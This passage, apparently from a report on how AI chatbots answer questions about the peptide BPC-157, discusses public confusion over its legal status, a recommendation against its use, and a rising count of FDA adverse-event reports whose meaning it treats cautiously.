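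Wider legal access may call for a longer warning. Matthew Zuckerman, a toxicologist at the University of Colorado, says that when Americans can legally buy something, they often assume the FDA has tested it (Harden, 2026, *Influencers Love Peptides, But Are They Safe and Effective?*). Baxt and Nadolsky report that some people misread the October policy as FDA approval, though HHS has said that the policy doesn't establish safety or effectiveness. Public Citizen's newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, had already recommended against using BPC-157 even if pharmacies were allowed to make it (*The FDA and the Unproven Peptide BPC-157*, 2026).

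AI systems should change their answers as soon as new information about harm appears, whatever the peptide's legal status. Money Talks News cites a *Forbes* count of 10 serious reports linked to BPC-157 in the FDA's database since 2021, eight of them from 2026. These reports don't show that the peptide was responsible, and the increase may reflect more users or more publicity. Future increases may also reflect the HHS policy, under which pharmacies are expected to report serious reactions. A chatbot should mention the reports to someone deciding whether to inject BPC-157, and explain why a rising count could reflect better reporting rather than greater danger.
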